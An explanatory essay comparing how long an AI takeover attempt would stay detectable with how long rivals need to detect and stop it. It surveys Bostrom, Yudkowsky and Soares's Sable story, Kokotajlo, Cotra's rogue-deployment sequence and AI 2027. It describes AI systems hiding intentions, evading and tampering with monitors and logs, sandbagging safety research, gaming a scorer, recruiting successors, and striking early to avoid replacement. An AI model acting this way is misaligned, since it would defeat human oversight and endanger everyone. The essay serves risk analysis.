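# How long an AI takeover would take, and how quickly rivals could detect and stop it

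## The two durations and how to compare them

An AI takeover is the seizure of lasting control over human affairs by an AI system, or by a small group of people who direct one. Researchers disagree about whether one could succeed, and a common reason for doubt is that rivals would notice the attempt and stop it. Several companies build AI systems of similar ability, states have armies and intelligence agencies, and nearly all of these companies and states would lose badly if a single AI system or its owners took power.

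The idea is older than the current generation of AI. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, told an audience at Stanford in October 2007 that humans would probably be unable to monitor machines that think faster than they do, "but AIs could monitor AIs". He imagined a large population of AI systems and humans under a kind of constitution, in which every member has an interest in stopping anyone who breaks the law. (A reader posted a transcript of the remark under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group.)

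But wanting to stop a takeover does little good if rivals act too late. The crowded-world argument therefore depends on how long the attempt remains open to interference compared with how long rivals need to interfere. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion that Grace led, saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional as long as its abilities grew at an ordinary pace, but he agreed that a very fast change could give one party a decisive lead, especially if it surprised most of the world.

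Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". An actor can have the advantage without using it. In the late 1940s the United States alone had atomic weapons, and some senior officers wanted to strike the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended, but no president did so. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale recounts this history and proposes a more testable definition that includes willingness. Under his definition, an actor has the advantage if it is able, and plausibly willing, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. This requires less than ruling the world, so an actor could achieve it much earlier.

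### The stages of a grab and of a response

A power grab, or takeover attempt, is a bid by an AI system, or by people directing one, to gain control that others cannot reverse. Whoever makes the attempt has to get through several stages, not always in the same order. They need access, which an AI system gains by escaping its developer's oversight and a person gains by taking command of a system that others were meant to share. (A rogue deployment consists of copies of an AI system that run without authorisation or oversight, on the developer's computers or elsewhere.) They need resources (money, computing power and human helpers), which they can use to compromise systems that belong to other people, such as banks, power grids or military networks. At some point they need physical force, from weapons and robots or from soldiers and police who follow their orders. They also have to disable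 the opponents who could still undo the takeover.

Bostrom lists abilities that would help an AI system at several of these stages. A system that excels at hacking could take over computing power, steal money and hijack infrastructure or military robots. One that excels at manipulation could recruit human supporters and talk its keepers into letting it out.

People who direct an AI system may start much further along. A chief executive already has access, and nobody finds it odd when a company runs its own model on its own chips. A post on *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog about advanced AI, describes a scenario in which police and armed forces depend entirely on one company's AI, which the company has secretly trained to obey its chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command. In that scenario, the government has already completed most of the stages for the company by buying its AI.

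Opponents must detect that something is wrong, attribute it (work out which system or actor is behind it), decide what to do, act, and wait for the action to take effect. The response time is the total time these steps take. The final wait is easy to forget. If a government orders data centres to switch off, the order doesn't take effect until the machines are off and no working copy of the AI survives elsewhere.

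Some of the steps can overlap, and opponents can occasionally skip one. If they cannot tell which AI system is responsible, they might shut down all of them, although they will probably take longer to make such a costly decision. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a simulation game in which the players did something similar, agreeing on an international shutdown and unplugging the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI system was already hiding on a few computers elsewhere, so the players judged that they had lost. The game illustrates how opponents could detect a threat, make the right decision and carry it out, but too late. It is not evidence about how long a real shutdown would take, because both the delay and the escape came from the people running and playing the game.

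### The condition and a worked example

On the side of the grab, the calendar divides at two moments. Before the first sign that opponents are able to notice lies the hidden phase. (Computer security has a related measure, dwell time, the period for which an intruder is inside a system before its owner detects the intrusion.) The other moment is the point of no return, after which opponents can no longer stop the attempt. The exposed time runs from the first noticeable sign to the point of no return. Rivals stop the grab only if

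*detection + attribution + decision + action + time to take effect < exposed time.*

Both durations start at the first sign that opponents could notice, even if nobody notices it then. If a warning sits unread in a log for a week, detection takes a week longer and a week of the exposed time passes.

In a made-up example, opponents need 10 days to detect an attempt, 2 to attribute it, 5 to decide and 7 to act, counting the time until the action takes effect. Their response time is therefore 24 days. If the attempt has 30 exposed days, they finish with 6 days to spare. If it has 15, the point of no return passes three days into their decision, and their action takes effect nine days late. Faster detection alone would let them stop the 15-day attempt only if they spotted the first sign in less than a day, because the other steps take 14 days and finishing exactly at the point of no return is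 too late.

The comparison depends on how often the response is fast enough, and averages can be a poor guide to that. If detection takes either 2 days or 18, with equal probability, its mean is still 10 days and the mean response time is still 24, which looks comfortably shorter than the 30 exposed days. But in the slow case the response takes 32 days, so half of all such attempts succeed.

The two durations also affect each other. Opponents who freeze the AI's money or seize some of its computers may lengthen the exposed time even if they cannot end the attempt. An AI that knocks out its opponents' communications slows their response.

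### Why total length matters less than exposed time

Suppose a takeover plan takes three years but shows no noticeable sign until the last two days. Opponents who need 24 days to stop a takeover would be as helpless against it as against an attempt that took two days from start to finish, and probably more so, since three years of preparation should make the final move stronger. If an attempt takes 60 days but is visible from the first morning, the same opponents have 36 days to spare. The three-year plan is slower by total length, but it is faster in the sense that matters to opponents because it gives them less time to act once they can see it.

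Anyone planning a power grab has reason to do as much of it as possible in the hidden phase. Pimpale separates public capabilities, which still work once everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which others could neutralise if they knew. His example of a covert capability is a drone swarm that an AI company keeps secret from the state. Such a weapon is useful only if its owner uses it, so Pimpale expects covert capabilities to do more harm. It also follows that the owner would want very little time to pass between the first sign of an attack and the attack itself. A public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, may not need to be used, because a credible threat may be enough to make others back down. If opponents cannot counter a public capability, the point of no return has passed by the time its owner reveals it, and the exposed time may be zero.

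A related quantity is breakout time, a term from nuclear non-proliferation for the time an actor needs to go from deciding to proceed to having a usable decisive capability. For every route to power, Pimpale asks how long someone would have to control a superintelligent system to complete it, such as whether a rogue employee could do it in a few hours or the leaders of a military coup in a few days. This question is useful for deciding how closely to guard such a system. But a breakout can happen entirely in secret, so a long breakout time does not guarantee a long exposed time.

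### The point of no return comes before visible control

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date to watch is the day people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so, rather than the day an AI system is openly in charge. That loss may come years before the obvious milestones.

Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and competitors will soon build and release their own. There is no time to persuade them otherwise, and the only way to oppose their systems is to release another unsafe one. The outcome is then settled even if the conquest takes years. In the second, many weaker AI systems are spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt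 to slow down. In the third, AI is not very capable in general but is so good at persuasion that public debate has broken down, and nobody can convince governments or AI projects to take the danger seriously. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about climate change, where the effects arrive long after people could have prevented them.

Kokotajlo's idea is broader than the point of no return in the condition above. His examples of the dependent economy and the ruined public debate don't require anyone to be attempting a power grab, so there is no exposed time to measure. For a deliberate attempt, the narrower meaning is more useful, namely the last moment at which opponents could still stop it. His argument still applies, and it means that opponents have less time than they appear to. If the AI system in the 30-day example visibly takes charge on day 30 but the point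 of no return fell on day 20, a response that takes effect on day 24 is four days too late, even though it comes six days before the visible takeover.

If the point of no return comes during the hidden phase, no response is fast enough, and only safeguards already in place can help. Kokotajlo adds that influence over the future might disappear gradually over several years. In that case there is no single deadline, and each day of delay lowers the chance of success. The two durations can still be compared, but the result is a probability rather than a yes or no.

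### Takeoff is not takeover

Much of the literature on speed concerns takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human to far superhuman ability, rather than takeover. For Bostrom, takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to modern information and tools, and ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He distinguishes three speeds of takeoff by what people would have time to do during each.

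| Takeoff | Length | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in turn, train new experts, build new security systems, negotiate and enforce treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply institutions and systems that already exist, with little time for analysis, experiment or difficult coordination |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond very simple or pre-planned actions, so the outcome depends on earlier preparation |

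The chance of detection also depends on the takeoff's speed. News of a slow takeoff would have plenty of time to get out. A small group of insiders might keep a moderate one secret, as in a covert military programme, but intelligence agencies already watching promising projects could have the state nationalise them or shut them down. In a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost.

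Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was improbable but did not rule it out. His argument has always been contested. Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) breaks it into steps and concludes that it does not hold as presented. She most doubts the step claiming that extra effort around the human level would either set off explosive growth or quickly bring AI to the "crossover", the point at which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. She also cites criticism from the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that a single project could rapidly match the capacity of the whole world.

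Writers also define the labels differently. For Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, a fast takeoff may last months and a slow one may last years, so a two-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and slow on theirs. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen usages, some of which don't use calendar time. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles within a single year. Tobias Baumann allows for "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. This adjustment suits the response side of the comparison, because a government that can pass an emergency law in a week can do more in a month than one that needs a year.

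### Why gradual progress does not settle the matter

Gradual progress can still be fast, so AI's step-by-step improvement doesn't mean a takeover would have to be slow. A contributor to an online discussion titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* prefers to speak of long and short takeoffs, because a perfectly smooth one can still be over very quickly.

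Tom Davidson, writing on *Planned Obsolescence* when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, points out that training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just finished training can run a great many copies. He uses an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and assumes it lasted four months, which gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 10¹² calculations, so the same chips could produce some 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens per second each. An imagined model two generations later could handle tens of millions of tasks at once. If that model did AI research as well as an average employee, a staff of hundreds would become a staff of tens of millions. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to overthrow humanity would then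 follow in less than a year.

The claim that the number of workers would multiply is firmer than any estimate of how much faster research would go, because researchers also need chips for experiments. Davidson himself says that the speed-up is hard to know and that companies could choose not to use AI in this way. But his account does not require a sudden jump in ability.

A fast rise in capability also turns a small lead into a large one. Bostrom imagines two projects six months apart, each of which takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover, and during those three months it may be able to disable the follower permanently. The example assumes the follower gains nothing from the leader's progress. Grace points out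 that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast during that period.

Even if researchers agreed on the speed of takeoff, they would not know how long a takeover would take. Takeoff speed is how quickly an ability develops, and a power grab may begin before takeoff is complete or long after it. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI prepares in secret between the takeoff and the strike. An AI system that took ten years to become dangerous could still carry out a takeover in a weekend if the weapons and compromised systems were ready. One that became superintelligent overnight might need a year to obtain physical force, and what its opponents could do in that year would depend on how much of its activity they could detect.

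## The view that it could be over in hours or days

People who expect a very fast takeover have in mind an AI system that acts on its own and has abilities far beyond any person's. They usually expect it to prepare unnoticed, then attack openly and finish before anyone can respond. The preparation might last a week or ten years, but they claim the AI would be exposed only very briefly.

### The argument

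Bostrom set out the classic sequence in *Superintelligence*. Once an AI system has improved itself to strong superintelligence, it prepares covertly, working out a robust plan and hiding its intentions from its programmers so that they don't switch it off. It acts openly only when it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide. Holden Karnofsky, summarising Bostrom in *AI could defeat all of us combined* on Cold Takes, writes that the system would be able to avoid any attempt "that humans might be able to detect and stop".

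Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a powerful AI system would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead "within the same second". In his example, the system uses the internet to pay or persuade someone, who doesn't know an AI is involved, to carry out a laboratory step. This produces molecular machinery that copies itself, spreads undetected and strikes on a timer. He offers this as a lower bound, since a more intelligent system should find a better plan than one a human thought of. Only the strike would take a second, and the machinery would need longer to multiply and spread beforehand.

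The argument has three premises:

1. **Foresight.** A system much more intelligent than people can predict how they would respond to a takeover attempt.
2. **Concealment.** It therefore shows nothing until it is nearly certain to succeed.
3. **New technology.** By then it has weapons and means of production that don't depend on human industry, so it has no need to raise an army or build factories in plain view.

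If all three premises hold, the AI system is exposed for only a short time, however long it spent preparing. This conclusion depends on the technology premise more than it seems to. A careful system with foresight and the ability to conceal its plans would reject any plan that might fail, but it may never find one it can accept. A quick and decisive means of attack also has to exist, and the system has to be able to get it without anyone noticing.

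Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence would probably reshape the world to suit its goals, whatever methods it used, "at least in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safeguards that people had arranged beforehand. Yudkowsky doesn't think peers would help, because he expects superintelligent systems to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, turned the argument into a story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI system, Sable, and tests it overnight on hard mathematics problems. The timetable below follows SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

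| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| First night | Sable runs on 200,000 chips for 16 hours. After an hour, its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring no longer reliably recognises thoughts of escape. It plants habits of thought that the next round of training will pass on to every later copy. |
| Days later | Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies on their networks begin to coordinate, steal the file that contains the model and obtain 2,000 chips to run it unwatched. They also replace a smaller model, Sable-mini, with one of Sable's own design before Galvanic releases it to the public. |
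| Next two months | Sable gathers money, human helpers, robots and routes into biological laboratories. |
| Three months after that | Sable sabotages rival AI companies but cannot reach some military laboratories. Soon afterwards it causes a pandemic with an engineered disease. |
| Six months after the outbreak | A tenth of humanity is dead, and nobody resists automation any longer. |
| The following two years | The disease returns, and robots replace the people who die. |
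| Three years after the first night | Sable comes to understand its own workings, redesigns itself and becomes superintelligent. It develops new molecular technology in about a week. |

The story lasts three years rather than days because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario", as they explain in an online supplement to the book (*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*). They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which might have made it superintelligent at once. The story would then have jumped from the overnight test to the final week. They present only the ending as a prediction. They compare the contest to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, where it is easy to predict that the human will lose even though nobody can predict Stockfish's moves.

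In the slow version, Sable's exposed time is long. Sable steals a very large file, takes over someone else's chips, commits fraud and alters Galvanic's records. Any of these could leave a sign that an investigator could notice, so the exposed time would begin within weeks of the first night, months before the pandemic. Humanity loses because nobody connects the signs. When the disease appears, police arrest a researcher who had been using a different AI system. Governments respond on an enormous scale, but they don't know whom they are fighting, and they devote every available chip in the world to running Sable-mini, which designs the treatments. The story mostly portrays a failure of attribution, and the point of no return is long past by the time Sable acquires its fast new technology.

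### Whether intelligence is enough to foresee the response

The chess comparison depends on both players starting with the same pieces on a board they can both see. A newly trained AI system starts with no money and no physical body, on computers that its opponents can switch off. It also has to predict people and institutions it may know very little about. A laboratory may have an undocumented monitoring system, and a government may panic over something trivial. Even Sable cannot get into the isolated military networks.

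Yudkowsky accepts that intelligence doesn't help in a simple enough game, and writes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses. But he thinks the real world contains so much that humans don't understand, including their own minds, that they could watch a winning strategy unfold and still not see why it worked. He also gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that took about a day of playing against itself to surpass everything people had learned about the board game Go. Learning that fast leaves no time to react. But AlphaZero knew the rules of Go exactly and could play millions of games inside a computer, whereas an AI system can't rehearse a takeover against real governments.

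The system may not need an exact forecast. A plan can succeed if it works under most of the responses that opponents might plausibly make, and a system that thinks quickly can check many of them. The foresight premise is therefore believable in a weak form, in which the system anticipates the obvious countermeasures and avoids plans they would defeat. Defenders shouldn't count on the attacker being careless. But the chess comparison doesn't establish the much stronger claim that the attacker would be nearly certain to succeed.

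The forecast also gets harder if the opponents have powerful AI of their own, an objection Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues with two endings. In one, a superintelligent system kills everyone suddenly after months of building around them. Buterin replies that a world with the technology for such an attack would also have far better defences than today's, and he asks what happens when both sides have the new powers. Yudkowsky and Soares see a problem with at least one kind of defence, since they think an AI system able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself.

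### Whether preparation can stay hidden

An AI can hide its thoughts more easily than its purchases, because hidden thoughts leave almost no evidence. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable, the scenario's AI, could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, on the first night but held back because a proof would have attracted attention. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues more generally that developers can't learn from a system's behaviour what it wants to hide from them, including how intelligent it is.

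An AI system that acquires money, computing power, laboratories or accomplices risks being noticed, because other people own these things or keep records of them. Suppose a plan requires 100 actions in the outside world, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them go unnoticed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 such actions, it falls to 5%. If the system is careful enough to reduce the risk to 0.1% per action, it can take 300 actions and still have a 74% chance of remaining hidden. These numbers are invented, and real risks are not independent, since one discovery can lead investigators to others. But they illustrate how long preparation increases the risk of discovery. To be nearly certain of remaining hidden, an AI system has to be extraordinarily careful or find a plan with very few steps.

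Yudkowsky's laboratory example is a plan of the second kind, which is part of its appeal to people who hold this view. Sable's preparation takes longer and relies on camouflage. Its copies earn wages as remote freelancers, using generated video to get through job interviews. Its crimes look like ones people already commit, so an investigator who uncovers one of its frauds is still far from discovering the takeover.

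Yudkowsky and Soares argue that closing off the obvious routes would not help much. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, also from the supplement, they consider stricter checks on laboratories that make DNA to order. A superintelligence, they write, could look for a less scrupulous laboratory abroad, or buy robots and build its own. They add that any channel that lets such a system do good also lets it do harm, and that the realistic time to stop it is before anyone creates it.

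This is a good reply to someone who thinks a particular safeguard would make a takeover impossible, but it is weaker as a reply about detection. A secret laboratory needs a building, equipment and electricity, and working around each safeguard takes extra actions that someone could notice. Even a safeguard that the system can get around may therefore lengthen the time in which it could be detected. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that a superintelligence will find a channel that nobody has thought of watching. That might be true, but no evidence could count against it, and people who doubt that such channels exist have little reason to be persuaded.

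### Whether experiments set a minimum time

A system that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person still has to wait for a cell culture to grow. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* and illustrate it with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them spent travelling on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse reduces the travelling to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip becomes only two and a half times faster. In general,

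*total time = waiting time + (thinking time ÷ speed-up in thinking).*

Suppose a research project would take human scientists ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for results. An AI system that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in less than five hours, but the project would still take five years because of the waiting. To finish in a week, the system would also have to cut the waiting by a factor of about 260.

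People who hold this view think a superintelligence could avoid or speed up much of the testing. Better reasoning can make some tests unnecessary, because existing data contain the answer. It could replace others with quicker tests, or with many rough ones run in parallel. It could build equipment that takes instructions directly from the AI, without laboratory staff. And if it couldn't decide between ten possibilities, it might skip the test and design a device that works in all ten cases.

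Their historical examples support a weaker conclusion than the one they need. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods. This shows that people can speed up a slow project by working on whatever is holding it up, but the better methods took years to arrive. They also point out that astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test Einstein's theory of general relativity on new data, although it already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. They add that scientists could have tested it in under a day with clocks on satellites. But scientists would have needed the satellites first, and building those takes time too.

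A theory can also be right long before anyone can build what it describes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Faster thinking would have shortened that gap, but engineers also had to build engines and find out how they failed.

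In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares use biology to show that fast, self-copying machinery is possible. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Evolution produced them without foresight, so they argue that an engineer should be able to do better. This makes the end product credible but leaves open how long it would take to invent. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, regards such comparisons as weak evidence on their own. It finds it plausible that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but says almost nobody has estimated how long a specific technology would take to develop under definite assumptions about the AI doing the work. The premise that a superintelligence could have decisive new technology within days is therefore largely untested, as is the opposite claim.

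DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is one piece of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. It learned to predict the shapes of a great many proteins, after critics had told him that even a superintelligence might be unable to work out how proteins fold. It learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, using computation to get far more out of old experiments. Waiting for experiments may therefore hardly delay a weapon if the data needed for it already exist, but otherwise somebody has to collect them.

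At first, an AI system would probably need people to do its physical research. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, objects that the system would depend on them until it had built its new technology. This dependence would slow it down and expose its work to people who might start asking questions.

If an AI has to run slow experiments, it is less likely to complete a takeover in days from start to finish. The period when people could detect the takeover might still be short, because the experiments lengthen it only to the extent that people can notice them.

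An attacker that needs a complicated new technology to work on its first full-scale use also has reason to test parts of it beforehand, and those tests give others more chances to detect the attacker. It can't rehearse a strike on the whole world, and a failed strike would reveal what it was doing. The problem resembles the one in Yudkowsky's best-known argument, that humanity must get the alignment of a dangerous AI system right on the "first critical try" because a failure leaves nobody alive to try again. *AGI Ruin* makes nearly the same point about a developer who wants to use an AI system to destroy the world's advanced chips, and who would have no chance to fail a thousand times "because people will notice".

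### Whether fear of replacement would force an early attempt

The argument so far depends on the attacker being able to wait without losing its chance. But companies often replace their models, and may retrain one whose behaviour worries them. Rivals may also build a stronger system. An AI system that expects any of this might attack while its chances of success are still poor, and its opponents would then be more likely to anticipate the attempt and stop it.

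Whether it should wait another month depends on how fast its chances are improving and how likely it is to lose its opportunity meanwhile. Striking now is better if

*chance of success now > (1 − risk of losing the opportunity) × chance of success next month.*

Suppose a takeover attempt has a 30% chance of success now and would have a 36% chance in a month. If the system has a 10% risk of being replaced before then, waiting gives it a 0.9 × 36%, or about 32%, chance of success, so it waits. If the risk is 20%, waiting gives it only about a 29% chance, so it acts now. This assumes that replacement is as bad for the system as a failed attempt. Replacement would matter less if the system's successor shared its goals. The system would also have less reason to attempt a takeover at all if cooperating would achieve enough of those goals.

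Yudkowsky expects the improvement to be fast. In his account, a system first seriously considers destroying humanity when it fully expects to win and sees too little chance that another month of waiting and growing would change its plan. A system in a weaker position has more reason to wait when it is improving quickly. If its chance of success would rise from 30% to 90% in a month, it should wait unless the risk of being replaced in that time is above two-thirds. A fast takeoff therefore supports the concealment premise, since the system would face this dilemma for less time than it would under slower progress.

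IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital system, because it does not age, could pursue a covert strategy for longer than human planners would ever consider. This would be the longest hidden phase of all, but the system would have to survive for decades among competitors that keep improving, and remain undetected throughout.

An attacker could also reduce the risk of being replaced, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story by running copies outside Galvanic's control, designing its own successor and sabotaging rival companies. Someone might notice any of these actions, and they don't remove the risk, because Sable can't reach the isolated military laboratories. The threat of competing AI systems leads it to attack before it is superintelligent. Because it attacks early, it still depends on existing industry, and the takeover lasts years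 in full view of its victims. Sable wins anyway because they misunderstand what they are seeing.

Competition puts people who direct an AI system under the same pressure. Yudkowsky estimates that about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that a developer with a safe and powerful system would have to use it quickly for a drastic act that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. Company or state leaders who wanted power for themselves could reason the same way, and might act despite poor odds because they expect to have no chance of success in two years.

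If weaker systems strike early and fail, the world gets a warning, though Yudkowsky doubts that developers could do much with it. He expects that training a system not to behave that way would produce patches that break in a more capable successor, and some other company might go ahead regardless. But a failed attempt would give opponents a reason to look for the next one before it begins, and the argument that a takeover would be exposed only very briefly assumes they have no such reason.

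## The view that it takes months or years and still succeeds

Some researchers expect a takeover to take months or years, with parts of it in plain view, and think it could still succeed. On this view, opponents may have enough time to respond after they can see it happening, but fail to act. They may rely on the AI system too much to switch it off, mistake the signs for something harmless, or disagree about what to do until it is too late.

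### From a foothold in one company to hard power

Ajeya Cotra described a detailed sequence of this kind in August 2026. She had just helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. (An agent is an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself.) In her account, AI systems act without human direction, starting inside the company that built them. She expanded on it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

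In the first step, some agents set up a rogue deployment, possibly for a petty reason. Cotra imagines agents that want to cheat on an impossible test. Their budget is fixed, so a second group with no budget limit and no job except helping them would be very useful. She supposes 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 rogue agents, using a share of the company's computing power small enough to escape notice.

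The deployment then has to stay hidden. Its agents could read the company's internal messages to learn whether staff suspect anything, pause their activity if so, and tamper with the logs that investigators would use. Cotra found it comforting that the July agents barely thought about human overseers, but she doubts this will last. Those agents believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts, and they worked hard to fool it. If they had read that people would check the transcripts instead, she thinks they would probably have worked as hard to fool people, without needing any new ability.

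In the third step, the rogue agents recruit successor models, which Cotra says companies train every few weeks. The agents could contact a new model as soon as it is running and tell it how to join them. With deeper access to the company's systems, they could alter the model's training data to make it loyal from the start. Each recruit would be better than the last at hiding and extending the deployment. For this reason Cotra worries most about rogue deployments inside a company, although she thinks agents might also set some up outside. An internal one can "hitch a ride on the intelligence explosion", because the company pays for the chips and research that make it stronger.

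Meanwhile, the company wants to move as fast as possible, so it gives AI systems more and more of its research and daily operations. The rogue agents could end up controlling both the company and the design of its future models. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, and in the last step the agents use that dependence to seize physical power.

Cotra's forecast covers only the start of this sequence. She expects that the most advanced agents will probably be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She told Patel that they might be able to do it already, and that otherwise it was "quite likely to be possible within six months" unless security improved dramatically. She is predicting a capability, which the agents may not use. She claims only that the rest of the sequence, up to a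 takeover, is plausible. She also wrote that the July attack felt more than halfway from the known cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. She was describing how much more serious the agents' behaviour had become, not the probability of a takeover.

The July attack gives the first two steps some support, since the agents coordinated without permission and tried to doctor their own records. But agents that later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters were so conspicuous, according to Cotra, that security staff shut them down very quickly. The later steps rest mostly on guesses about what companies and governments will do. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 17% chance. The real chance is probably higher if Cotra is right that a foothold makes the later steps easier, and lower if companies start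 looking for unauthorised agents now that they know such agents can exist.

This kind of takeover can't happen faster than companies train models and people hand over work to them, so it would probably take many months at least. But it could be detectable for only a short part of that time. If the agents control the monitoring, the takeover would stay hidden for most of those months, and outsiders might see no sign of it until the company can no longer operate without the agents.

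### *AI 2027*: detected in September, still running in November

*AI 2027* gives dates for a similar story. OpenBrain, the leading American company, is about two months ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The table covers the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its model Agent-3 as researchers. Without its human staff, research would go half as fast. |
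| August 2027 | The US government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anyone detects something suspicious. |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 arrives, with 300,000 copies thinking about 50 times faster than people. It handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-3 finds evidence against it. |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo. Foreign leaders demand a pause. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. |
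| November 2027 | Agent-4 completes Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. |
| By mid-2030 | The AI kills all humans. |

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gives the last date and adds that the AI's motive is to make room for more solar panels and data centres.

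OpenBrain detects the problem quickly. Agent-3 notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes produce false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could give China the lead.

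The opponents know which system to suspect, have agreed on a way to shut it down, and meet in time, but they make the wrong decision. The committee already has the warning when it votes, so faster detection would help only if it also produced better evidence. Long deliberation also helps Agent-4, because its copies do a year of work every week and a month of meetings gives them roughly four years' worth.

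The October vote is the best candidate for the point of no return. The scenario's other ending, in which people stay in control, branches off there, and by November OpenBrain's newest model is working for Agent-4. The public learns of the danger in October 2027, but the loss of control becomes unmistakable only with the killings, more than two and a half years later. Opponents had one or two months to act, rather than the nearly three years between the first evidence and the killings.

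This scenario is fictional, and its authors chose how the committee voted. One changed vote would have produced a tie. The authors also say they explored many other branches and are not particularly attached to this one. The scenario shows how disagreement could defeat a response that was otherwise fast enough, but it is not evidence of how often real committees would make the same choice.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more than once. According to the Irish Examiner, an update moved its expected date for AI that can code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, and set 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo commented that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his timelines had already been longer than 2027 when it came out. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then shortened his timelines, moving his median date for an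 "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's timelines slightly shorter again.

These forecasts concern when AI will become capable enough to attempt a takeover, so they don't change the gap between the warning and the vote. But the competitive pressure behind the vote may be greater than the scenario assumed. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind. More companies could then resist a takeover, but any company that pauses loses its lead in half the time.

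### Large numbers and deep dependence

Cotra and *AI 2027* both expect AI to become far more capable along the way. Karnofsky argued in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) that this might not be necessary. Besides Bostrom's scenario of a superintelligent system, he considers AI systems that are about as capable as people but extremely numerous. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies wanted to disempower humanity and worked together, people would face something like a large hostile country. The copies could make money, recruit human allies and look for somewhere to run where nobody could turn them off.

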